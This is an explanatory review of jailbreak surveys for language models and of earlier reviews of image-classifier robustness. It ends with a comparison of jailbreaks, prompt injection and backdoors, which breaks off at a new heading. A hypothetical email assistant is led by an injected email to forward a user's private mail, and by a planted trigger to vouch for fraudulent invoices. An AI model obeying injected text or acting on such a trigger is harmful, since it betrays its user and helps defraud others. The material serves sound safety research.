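# Surveys of jailbreak attacks and defenses for language models

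## Jailbreaks, safety training and what a survey does

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. The word comes from smartphones. From 2007 on, iPhone owners "jailbroke" their phones to get past Apple's restrictions (Chen, Li and colleagues, *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, 2026). ChatGPT users began to trade jailbreaks on blogs and social media shortly after OpenAI launched it in November 2022. Within a year, researchers were publishing surveys of jailbreaks, which are review papers that collect and classify the known attacks and discuss the defenses others have proposed. Dozens of these surveys now exist, and they disagree even on what a survey should cover.

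### How a model comes to refuse

In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web and some of it harmful. This stage does not give it a habit of refusing requests. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting mismatch between what the model has learned, which is to continue text, and what users want, which is for it to follow instructions usefully and safely. Developers reduce this mismatch in two further stages. In instruction tuning, they train the model on pairs of an instruction and a good response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's preferences between responses, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those preferences, and adjust the language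 model toward responses that score well. Safety training is the part of this work that deals with harmful requests, for which the rewarded response has usually been a refusal.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's procedure in more detail in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. For the reasoning models o1 and o3, OpenAI's researchers gave a model a written safety policy and a user's request, recorded its reasoning and answer, and discarded the examples with unsafe answers. They then trained on the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so that the model learned to apply the policy without seeing it. Next, they used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on whether the model had refused correctly.

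Training of this kind draws a line through the space of requests. On one side the model answers in full, and on the other it declines. Yuan and colleagues found that wording alone could move a request across the line: o3 gave full technical details in reply to a neutrally phrased question and refused a blunter question that asked for the same information. For GPT-5 they changed the reward. Two reward models score each response, one for safety ($s$) and one for helpfulness ($h$), both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product:

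$$r = h \cdot s$$

In what OpenAI calls safe-completion training, an answer that plainly breaks the policy earns no reward, however useful it is. A general answer that stays within the policy, or a refusal that points to a legitimate alternative, earns more than a bare refusal, which is safe but not very helpful. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, a model trained this way gave safer answers to ambiguous requests than a matched model with refusal training, and did about as well on openly malicious ones. OpenAI ran the comparison on its own models and used a reasoning model as the grader, so the size of the gain should be treated with some caution.

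*ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models toward constructive answers, describes refusal training as the traditional and most common method, with safe completions as a growing alternative. Safe completions make jailbreaks harder to count, because a refusal is easy to recognize, while judging whether a partial answer stayed within a policy requires knowing the policy and reading the answer.

### What counts as a jailbreak

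The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2025) define a jailbreak as an attack that the system's own user makes through prompts in order to get around restrictions on the model's output. (In a prompt injection, by contrast, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads.)

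Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of the type that security conferences call a systematization of knowledge, put the idea formally. Take a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $T$ to it and sends the result:

$$P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}}), \qquad R = M(P_j)$$

A judge then compares the response $R$ with the original request and returns true if the jailbreak worked and false otherwise. The judge does not receive $P_j$, because the transformation may have changed the wording too much for anyone to match the response to the attacker's intent.

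That version treats a response as a single event. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a different paper with the same label, bring in chance, since a language model samples its output and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Their attacker looks for the prompt $P$ that makes success against a harmful goal $G$ as probable as possible:

$$\sup_{P} \; \Pr_{R \sim \text{LLM}(P)}\left[\text{JUDGE}(R, G) = \text{True}\right]$$

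In practice, testers can count a prompt that fails twice and works on the third try as a failure, a success or a one-in-three success.

Both formulas rely on the judge to decide what counts as harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025) that "harmful" has no formal definition, whereas an image is misclassified if its label is wrong. They add that a literal reading includes trivial cases, such as a user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. That user has obtained harmful output but learned nothing new about the model's weaknesses. The o3 example raises a further problem, because the text alone doesn't show what the user intends. An attacker who rewords a refused question until it sounds innocent has committed a jailbreak under the definition of Xu and colleagues, but a fireworks technician could type the same words with no such aim.

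### Why researchers publish them

Shayegani and colleagues give two reasons for studying attacks on machine-learning systems: to find out how a system behaves in the worst case, and to improve it, for instance by training it on the attacks. Their history of the subject suggests a third reason, which is to test later models. The early jailbreaks were already public when academics began studying them, and people soon collected them into test sets. *Jailbreaking LLMs and Agentic Systems*, a 2025 tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argued that two years of work on attacks and defenses had produced safer models. It cited OpenAI's o-series and Anthropic's Claude 3 as markedly more robust, but conceded that acceptable safety was still some way off.

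One objection to publishing attacks is that anyone can then use them. Shayegani and colleagues give some evidence for this when they describe how several research groups used lessons from hand-written jailbreaks to build automated methods that produced stronger ones. Publication probably helps developers more than attackers when developers can fix the weakness, and less when they cannot. The surveys mostly assume that publication is justified.

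### The terms the surveys share

A *threat model* specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A company with a public chatbot might assume an attacker who wants instructions for a crime, knows nothing about the model's internals and can send as many messages as the service allows. The threat model determines which methods count as attacks. Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who can fine-tune the model, while *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes fine-tuning as a class of jailbreak.

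*White-box* access means access to the model's weights and gradients (the quantities that show how a small change to the input would change the output), which someone has when they run a downloaded open-weight model on their own computer. *Black-box* access means access to inputs and outputs only, as when someone types into a commercial chatbot. Some services also return the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word. Yi and colleagues classify attacks that use these probabilities as white-box, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call the same access black-box. A reader who compares "black-box" results across papers therefore has to check whether the term includes access to these probabilities.

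The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides from the output whether an attack succeeded. It might be a second language model that reads the request and the response and returns "true" if the response supplies what the user requested. Early judges were cruder and searched the response for stock phrases.

*Attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the judge finds a success. These two measures can give very different rates from the same data. If a tester tries each of 100 harmful requests ten times and gets exactly one success on each, the rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by requests.

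A *guardrail* is a separate filter that checks a model's inputs, internal states or outputs and blocks some of them. One example is a small classifier that reads each incoming message and returns a stock refusal when it detects an attack. An attack succeeds only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the model still produces harmful content. Wang and colleagues therefore report a pass rate for the guardrail alone and an attack success rate for the whole system. For an input filter, the attack success rate can't exceed the pass rate, because the model may still refuse a prompt that gets past the filter. They also measure how many harmless requests the guardrail blocks, because otherwise a guardrail that blocked everything would score best.

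A *static test* runs a defense against a fixed set of known attacks, such as last year's published jailbreaks. In an *adaptive test*, the attacker knows how the defense works and revises the attack to get past it. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive tests on twelve published defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though the original evaluations of most of the defenses had found attack success rates near zero.

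### What a survey is for

The survey by Shayegani and colleagues is most clearly aimed at newcomers. It opens with a long primer on language models for security researchers and on security for language researchers, and it comes with slides from a conference tutorial. Developers will find the survey by Yi and colleagues more useful, because it includes a table with a one-line description of each of six classes of attack and eight classes of defense. Yi and colleagues also name policymakers among their readers, but most of their survey catalogues algorithms, and the NIST taxonomy would be more useful to a policymaker. Vassilev and colleagues wrote that taxonomy for people who govern AI systems as well as those who build them, and it has an executive summary and a glossary for non-experts. They decline to say how much risk is acceptable because, they say, this depends on the use.

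Researchers also cite surveys in place of the original papers, a use that survey authors seldom mention. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) cites at least six surveys of language-model safety or jailbreaking. Through such citations, an error or an odd category in a popular survey can spread to many other papers.

The main surveys, in order of first appearance:

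- October 2023: Shayegani and colleagues sort attacks by the kind of system under attack, from text-only models to systems of several models.
- July 2024: Yi and colleagues set attacks and defenses side by side and chart which defense works against which attack.
- October 2024: Peng, Chen and colleagues, in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), cover jailbreaks together with prompt injection, and have since revised the text to take in work through 2026.
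- June 2025: Wang and colleagues review guardrails only, and test them.
- January 2026: Chen and colleagues treat language models and vision-language models (which take images as well as text) in one scheme.
- May 2026: Xu and colleagues combine a taxonomy with their own measurements of attacks, defenses and judges.

Authors usually justify a new survey by pointing to a gap in earlier ones, and they sometimes overstate the gap. Yi and colleagues wrote that previous surveys, including the one by Shayegani and colleagues, had not gone into defenses, but that survey spends about five pages on them. Chen and colleagues include a table comparing their survey with nine earlier ones on five topics, in which only theirs covers all five. The table omits the survey by Shayegani and colleagues, which had covered both attacks and defenses for models that accept images more than two years earlier.

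Despite these differences, the surveys have the same parts: scope, categories, explanation, measurement, verdicts on defenses, and updating. Scope is which work a survey includes and how that work was found. Peng and colleagues describe a keyword search of the main academic databases for work from 2022 to 2026, with some weight given to citation counts, which favors older work. Categories are the survey's taxonomy. Yi and colleagues divide attacks first by the attacker's access, and Peng and colleagues by how the attacker produces the prompt, so the two surveys can group the same attack with quite different ones.

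Surveys offer different explanations for why jailbreaks work. Chen and colleagues attribute them to gaps in the training data, the ambiguity of language and randomness in generation, which would make some jailbreaks unavoidable. Vassilev and colleagues point to inputs that the model can interpret but its safety training never covered, and to conflicts between safety and following instructions. Developers can work on both of these problems.

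Surveys also cover measurement, including the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, the success rate and any other metrics their authors choose. Xu and colleagues use fourteen metrics, seven of them for attacks, because two attacks with equal success rates may differ in how reliably they work a second time. Developers read the verdicts on defenses first, but the evidence for those verdicts is uneven. Yi and colleagues base their chart of defenses and attacks on experiments from other researchers' papers. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks and 5 defenses themselves, so their results are comparable but their list is much shorter.

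Updating is the part of a survey's work most easily neglected, because authors have little reason to return to a finished paper. Peng and colleagues did update theirs, and their six families of attack now include attacks by autonomous agents and attacks on a model's reasoning, both of which they regard as developments of 2025 and 2026. NIST first published its guidelines in January 2024, and its staff and their co-authors had restructured the section on generative AI by the final version of March 2025.

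## What reviews of image-classifier robustness established

An image classifier is a model that assigns a label, such as "dog" or "stop sign", to a picture. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues discovered that a change too small for a person to notice could make a deep neural network mislabel a picture. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Thousands of papers on attacks and defenses followed, and researchers tried to sort them in reviews. In the process they worked out how to describe an attacker and, after many mistakes, how to test a defense.

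### Goal, knowledge and capability

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the subject back further, to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by changing a few well-chosen words. They describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be to slip something past a system that otherwise works normally, to make the system useless to everyone, or to extract private information from it. The attacker may also want one particular wrong label or be content with any. Knowledge has four components:

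$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of features the model uses, $f$ the learning algorithm and $w$ the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. An attacker who lacks the data and the parameters can collect similar data, train a substitute model and develop the attack on that, since attacks often transfer between models. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows at least that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals.

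Capability covers whether the attacker can tamper with the training data or only with inputs to the finished model, and which changes the application allows. A malware author can rewrite a program to get past a detector, but the program must still do its damage. Let $\Phi$ be the set of altered inputs that the application allows, and let $\mathcal{A}(z, \theta)$ measure how well an altered input $z$ serves the attacker's goal. The best attack is then

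$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z \in \Phi} \mathcal{A}(z, \theta)$$

A claim that a system is secure therefore holds only for a particular $\theta$ and $\Phi$, and only if the tester came close to finding that maximum. Biggio and Roli give an example where the tester didn't. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov proposed a detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear version of it. They guessed that the nonlinearity protected the detector, but their attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio, Roli and their coworkers then used the classifier's gradient to choose what to change, which worked on nonlinear classifiers too. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to show that their guess had been wrong.

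Biggio and Roli also distinguish reactive from proactive defense. A reactive designer waits for each new attack and then fixes the system, while a proactive designer simulates attacks before releasing it. They use the example of spammers, who began putting their text inside images in 2005. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers responded by adding visual noise. Biggio and Roli favor the proactive approach because a reactive designer can't prevent an attack nobody has seen yet, though they grant that reacting is sometimes cheaper and more effective.

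Biggio and Roli's main complaint is that deep-network researchers kept rediscovering what security researchers already knew. Substitute models and attacks that take many small gradient steps both reappeared as new ideas after 2014. Much of the overlooked work was Biggio and Roli's own, so they aren't neutral, but the publication dates they give support the complaint.

### Measuring the size of an attack

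For images, researchers usually limit the attacker by distance. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define an adversarial example as an altered image $x'$ that the model $f$ mislabels and that lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the original image $x$. A common choice of distance is the largest change to any single value in the image, known as the $\ell_\infty$ norm. With $y$ as the correct label, the conditions are

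$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne y$$

A change within this limit is a norm-bounded perturbation. The most common limit in the results below is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Image files typically store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. An attacker with a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) can raise or lower every color value by up to eight steps, so a value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128.

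Carlini and colleagues then define robustness as the model's average loss $L$ (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse) when the attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\ \mathcal{D}(x,x') < \varepsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\right]$$

Researchers usually can't compute this maximum exactly, because there are too many permitted images to check. Instead, they run an attack and report the share of images that the model still labels correctly. This share is only an upper bound on the model's true accuracy under attack, since a better attack can lower it. Most of the problems described below came from treating this bound as the true accuracy.

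Testing at a single value of $\varepsilon$ can also mislead, because a defense that works against small perturbations may fail against larger ones. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, in what they call a security evaluation curve. They did this for a humanoid robot's vision system that recognizes 28 objects. One version rejected any image too unlike its training data, which helped against small perturbations but caused some extra errors on unaltered images. It stopped helping against larger perturbations because the network's internal representation of an attacked image had become indistinguishable from that of the wrong object, even though the image still looked nothing like that object.

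The distance limit is a simplification. It excludes a sticker on a stop sign, which changes a few pixels a lot, and a rotated photograph, which changes nearly all of them. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model highly limited but still think it is useful, because a model that fails under a narrow attack will almost certainly fail under a realistic one.

### How Akhtar and Mian worded their verdicts

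Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, wrote what they describe as the first comprehensive survey of these attacks in computer vision. They sort defenses by what the defender changes:

- **Training or input.** The developer trains the model on adversarial examples (adversarial training), or processes each image before the model sees it, for instance by compressing or resizing it.
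- **The network.** The developer alters the model itself, by adding layers or by changing the function it learns to minimize.
- **Add-ons.** The developer leaves the model alone and attaches a second one, which cleans up suspicious images or rejects them.

They further divide the network changes and add-ons into complete defenses, which try to label an attacked image correctly, and detectors, which only flag it.

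Biggio and Roli's complaint about neglected security research applies here to some extent. Papernot, McDaniel, Sinha and Wellman published a systematization of machine-learning security, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, in 2016. Akhtar and Mian cite it in their introduction as a reference for malware detection, in a list of applications of deep learning.

A developer can tell from the three groups roughly how much work a defense would take, but has to rely on the wording of each entry to find out whether it works, and that wording is inconsistent. Defensive distillation is the clearest case. Papernot and colleagues proposed this method, in which the developer trains a network, records the probabilities it gives to each label for the training images, and trains the network again on those probabilities. Small changes to an image then have less effect on the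 output. Carlini and Wagner designed three attacks in response. Akhtar and Mian report in their section on attacks that distillation "almost completely fails" against them. But in their section on defenses, where a developer would look, they write that the attacks "are claimed to be successful", so anyone who read only that section would think the result was in dispute.

The entry on JPEG compression is better because it covers which attacks the defense has been tested against and how the defense affects accuracy on ordinary images. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, and several groups hoped it would discard the perturbation too. Dziugaite and colleagues found that it undid much of the damage from the fast gradient sign method, a quick, single-step attack, but they concluded that compression alone was far from an effective defense. Das and colleagues reported encouraging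 results against that attack and one other. Akhtar and Mian point out that Das and colleagues gave no analysis of stronger attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's, and that Shin and Song had already made adversarial images that survive compression. Akhtar and Mian add that heavy compression lowers accuracy on ordinary images, while light compression often leaves the perturbation in place.

Other entries lack this detail. Akhtar and Mian report that random resizing makes adversarial examples less effective, but they don't say how strong the attacks were. They generally give firm verdicts only on defenses against which someone had already published a successful attack, and are vague about the rest. In their closing remarks, they do ask researchers who propose new defenses to estimate how well these would hold up against obvious countermeasures.

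### Nine defenses in 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) supplied those countermeasures in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined the nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose authors claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They tested each defense under the threat model its authors had chosen, so nobody could object that the test used a different one.

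Seven of the nine defenses depended on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Most strong attacks use the gradient to find the small change to an input that most increases the model's error. A defense can make this search fail without eliminating the adversarial examples. Some of the seven included a step with no usable gradient. Others added randomness, so that the gradient differed on every run, or chained together so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues got around these obstacles by using smooth approximations and averaging over the randomness. They circumvented six defenses completely and one partially.

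Athalye and colleagues broke several defenses, including JPEG compression, which Guo and colleagues had tested with four other ways of processing images, and a form of random resizing. The paper proposing the resizing defense had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues ran one and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. They partly succeeded against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generative model; their attack worked 45% of the time.

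The total of seven includes a measure of how adversarial examples differ from ordinary images, which its developers told Athalye and colleagues they had not meant as a defense. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) overstates the result by crediting Athalye and colleagues with circumventing all seven, without mentioning that one success was partial.

The two defenses that survived both used adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the version by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a limit of 0.031, so it still mislabeled more than half of the attacked images. Akhtar and Mian's account of this defense held up well. Their survey had given its accuracy as 45% and singled it out as the only defense with an extensive evaluation.

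### The advice of 2019, and thirteen more defenses

Carlini and colleagues drew advice from these failures. An author should state a threat model precisely enough for others to disprove the claim, assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, and try hard to break it. Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because those attacks were tuned to other defenses. Carlini and colleagues also advise attackers not to count an adversarial example as a break if it lies beyond the distance up to which the defense is claimed to be robust.

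Several of the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend need no new attack. An attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step, and a larger perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ should give a higher success rate. With no limit, the attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the whole picture. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably faulty. They also want researchers to count an image as misclassified if any of the attacks fools the model on it. Suppose one attack works on half of the test images and another works on the other half. Each attack alone leaves the model with 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both reduces its accuracy to zero.

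They ask authors to report accuracy on unaltered images, compare new defenses only with defenses that nobody has broken, and release their code, noting that Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as testing them. They also warn against using their checklist mechanically, because a useless defense could pass every item, and the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses known at the time, did not pass them all.

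By 2020 nearly all new defense papers included an adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined how good these tests were. They chose thirteen defenses from the main machine-learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and circumvented all of them. Almost all of the original papers had reported adaptive tests, but these often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without reworking it for the new one.

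One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, in order to make the gradient useless to attackers. The original evaluation used attacks of 20 to 40 steps. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. The model had also been adversarially trained, so the defense had made that training less effective. Another defense, based on generative models, was random enough to mislabel unaltered images 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the defense failed.

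The table compares the results first reported for six defenses with what later testers found. The datasets and limits differ, so the rows can't be ranked against each other.

| Defense | Retested | Authors' result | Result on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (a coarser code for pixel values) with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% accuracy | 30% |
| Image processing, strongest version | 2018 | over 60% accuracy | 0% |
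| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% accuracy | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans images with a generative model) | 2018 | 46% accuracy | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
| *The Odds Are Odd* (detects images that react unusually to noise) | 2020 | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% |

Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defenses for variety, not at random, so their success in breaking all thirteen can't be used to estimate how many defenses fail in general. But they published the result for every defense they picked, and all the defense authors who replied to them accepted that the attacks worked. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single attack would have beaten all thirteen.

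### Whether the reviews kept up

The February 2018 version of Akhtar and Mian's survey does not cite the paper by Athalye and colleagues, which appeared at almost the same time. The omission is understandable, but it left the survey's entry on random resizing out of date almost as soon as it was published.

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) covers the work since their 2018 survey, a period in which more than 3,000 further papers appeared. It improves a good deal on the earlier survey, which defined a threat model as the types of attack that a paper considers. The new definition is the full set of conditions under which someone designs and tests a defense. The 2021 survey has a section on certified defenses, which come with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label, and notes that most of these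 proofs cover only one kind of distance. It also discusses adaptive attacks and cites Tramèr and colleagues.

But the entries for individual defenses don't reflect that discussion. Akhtar and colleagues present k-Winners-Take-All as a way to secure models against gradient-based attacks and describe how Defense-GAN cleans an image, without mentioning that both defenses were broken. They list a detector with "asymmetric" adversarial training as hardened against adaptive attacks, though it too was among the thirteen. The new text on JPEG compression is worse than the old one. It states that compressed adversarial images lose much of their power to fool a model, but drops the earlier caveat about stronger attacks.

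A leaderboard avoids part of this problem because its maintainers can test every defense in the same way and add new ones as they appear. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced one for image classifiers, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as still the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness. RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks. AutoAttack computes new adversarial examples for each model, so it is much stronger than a static test, but nobody studies each defense and designs an attack for it. If Tramèr and colleagues are right about automation, a high rank is good evidence that a familiar kind of defense is robust, but weaker evidence for an unusual one.

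The leaderboard also leaves out ordinary models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* makes that comparison. The newest robust models come closer to ordinary ones than early robust models did, but the gap is still substantial, especially on the hundred-class dataset CIFAR-100. The wider problem of defending against adversarial examples also remains unsolved. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training still works but scales poorly to large models, and certified defenses typically rule out only perturbations smaller than a person could notice.

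### Lessons for a reviewer

Most of these lessons could apply to a survey of language models, because only the distance formula is specific to images.

1. Give the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes next to every result. A success rate means little without them.
2. Treat accuracy under attack as an upper bound, and name the attack that produced it.
3. If someone has broken a defense, put that in the defense's own entry. Readers look up defenses one at a time.
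4. Write "nobody has tested this against a strong attack" where that is the case. "Encouraging results" will sound to most readers like a mild recommendation.
5. Give more weight to tests by outsiders. Defense authors who ran adaptive tests on their own work still overestimated it, sometimes by 50 percentage points.
6. Report results at several attack strengths, along with the accuracy lost when there is no attack.
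7. When a defense combines several parts, check whether the strongest part does better alone.
8. Search the older security literature, where the same attack may have a different name.
9. Date each verdict, and recheck the old ones before carrying them into a new edition.

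## Where surveys draw the line between jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors

The reviews of image classifiers showed that a success rate means little unless the reader knows what the attacker wanted. This is often hard to find out from surveys of language models, because they use "jailbreak" for several quite different attacks. Two of these, prompt injection and backdoors, have their own names. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone plants in a model during training and that a trigger later activates.

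### Three attacks on an email assistant

Suppose a company sells an email assistant built on a language model. It reads a user's inbox, summarizes new messages, and drafts and sends replies.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, a user asks for a message that will trick pensioners into giving up their bank details. The model refuses, and he rewords the request until it complies. The model has then done what its user wanted but broken the developer's rule about what it may write. The victims are the people who receive the message.

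In a prompt injection, the user does nothing wrong. For example, a stranger sends her an email containing instructions meant for her assistant. When she asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the stranger's message, follows the instructions, and forwards her private correspondence to him. The assistant has broken a rule about whose instructions it follows rather than a rule about content, because forwarding mail is an ordinary task that she could have requested herself.

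A backdoor takes longer to set up. Months before the assistant launches, someone secretly adds examples to the training data that teach the model to describe any email containing a certain phrase as trustworthy. The assistant passes its tests because the testers don't know the phrase. Later, anyone who knows it can get a fraudulent invoice past the assistant's users.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Backdoor |
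|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | An outsider who writes something the model reads | Someone who can alter the training data or the model |
| Usual victim | People outside the conversation | The user, or the company running the assistant | Whoever relies on the model when the trigger appears |
| When | During use | During use | Planted in training, set off during use |
| Rule broken | What the model may produce | Whose instructions it may follow | Who may shape its behavior |

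A single attack can combine jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors, though a survey can still classify each step. Vassilev and colleagues, in the NIST taxonomy, describe poisoned training data that turns a word or phrase into a universal jailbreak, so that the model complies with any harmful request that accompanies it. One person could plant such a phrase in the model behind an email assistant, and another could type it. A stranger who sends the assistant a prompt injection by email could also include a jailbreak, if he wanted something that the model's safety training would otherwise stop.

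### How surveys blur the lines

Peng and colleagues name prompt injection and jailbreaking as two kinds of attack in their abstract, but they list prompt injection and backdoors among the strategies for jailbreaking in their background section. They define jailbreaking as getting a model to produce content that violates its guidelines, but the attacker's objectives they list include leaking private information and gaining control of the model's behavior. The stranger's email therefore fits those objectives better than the definition.

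The confusion carries over into Peng and colleagues' catalogue of attacks, where one category contains both PAIR and PromptInject. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another gives a harmful answer. PromptInject automates "goal hijacking", which replaces an application's task with the attacker's, and "prompt leaking", which gets the application to reveal its developer's instructions. Neither goal hijacking nor prompt leaking requires harmful content, yet Peng and colleagues describe the results as jailbreak prompts.

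Yi and colleagues stretch the term differently. They include fine-tuning attacks, although they define jailbreaking by its use of adversarial prompts and fine-tuning retrains the model without changing the prompt. In the email example, the user would download the model, train his own copy to stop refusing, and then ask for the scam letter in plain words. This isn't a backdoor either, because there is no trigger and he isn't hiding the change from anyone who uses the model.

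For this class, Yi and colleagues report one study in which fine-tuning on 340 harmful examples produced a model that gave harmful output 95% of the time, and another in which a cheap form of fine-tuning brought the refusal rate below 1%. These results matter a great deal to developers who release a model's weights or sell fine-tuning as a service, but hardly at all to those who offer only a chat window. Yi and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on mostly harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals, which is a safety problem even when there is no attacker. The NIST taxonomy has a separate entry, fine-tuning circumvention, for deliberate attempts.

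A third group of papers classes both jailbreaks and prompt injection as "prompt hacking". Yi and colleagues cite one such paper by Schulhoff and colleagues, who ran a competition and classified the techniques the competitors used. The term suits a catalogue of techniques fairly well, since the same technique may serve either goal, but it is less useful for describing who is at risk.

Sander Schulhoff, the organizer, explains in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024) that he used to think of prompt injection as tricking a model into doing anything bad, and of jailbreaking as the special case that breaks a company's terms of service. A conversation on X later persuaded him that they were separate problems. His old view was the reverse of the scheme in Peng and colleagues, where prompt injection is a kind of jailbreaking.

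The security industry still often treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used references do so, both the 2025 list of top risks from the software-security group OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Pillar Security sells security products, so it has an interest in customers seeing the two as separate problems, but its claim about the references is easy to check.

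### NIST's categories and Willison's test

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls. An attacker may want to disrupt the service, make the system work against its purpose, obtain private information, or enable misuse by getting around the owner's restrictions. They may be able to send the model queries, change documents or web pages it will read, alter its training data, or modify the model itself.

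These two questions are enough to separate the attacks on the email assistant. The misbehaving user has query access and wants misuse. The stranger controls a document and wants private information. Vassilev and colleagues call his attack *indirect* prompt injection and note that it often harms the primary user. Whoever planted the backdoor controlled training data, so that attack falls under the supply chain section. That section covers risks that a survey of prompts would miss. For instance, datasets often consist of lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put new content there. Backdoors can also survive later safety training, so a company that builds on someone else's model can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove them.

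The taxonomy's labels are less consistent than its categories. Vassilev and colleagues call any attack a user makes through prompts a "direct prompting attack". A jailbreak is one kind, and "direct prompt injection" is another, in which the user adds instructions that compete with those of the application's designer. But their advice on defenses uses "direct prompt injection" for nearly the whole class, and their index lists the class as "Prompt Injection". The index therefore places jailbreaks under prompt injection, much as the OWASP list does.

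The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, after Riley Goodside had drawn attention to the attack. *Prompt injection* collects several years of Willison's posts on the subject. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he writes that he named it after SQL injection, in which a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text as a command. Language-model applications have a similar weakness, because the application combines the developer's instructions with text from somewhere else and the model receives it all as one stretch of words.

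By March 2024, Willison (2024) was complaining that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His definitions, quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, separate the two by target. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text, so an attack that doesn't rely on joining the two isn't prompt injection. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model.

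Under Willison's test, the attacker can be the user. In his example, the user of a translation app types a new instruction instead of text to translate and gets a poem about a pirate. He counts this as prompt injection, though nobody is hurt. Vassilev and colleagues would call it direct prompt injection. Under the narrower definition, in which a third party hides the instructions, it is not an injection, and it is not a jailbreak either, because the poem breaks no safety rule. The disagreement matters little for the email assistant, because all of these definitions distinguish the user who wants a scam letter from the stranger who wants the user's mail.

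### What the merger costs

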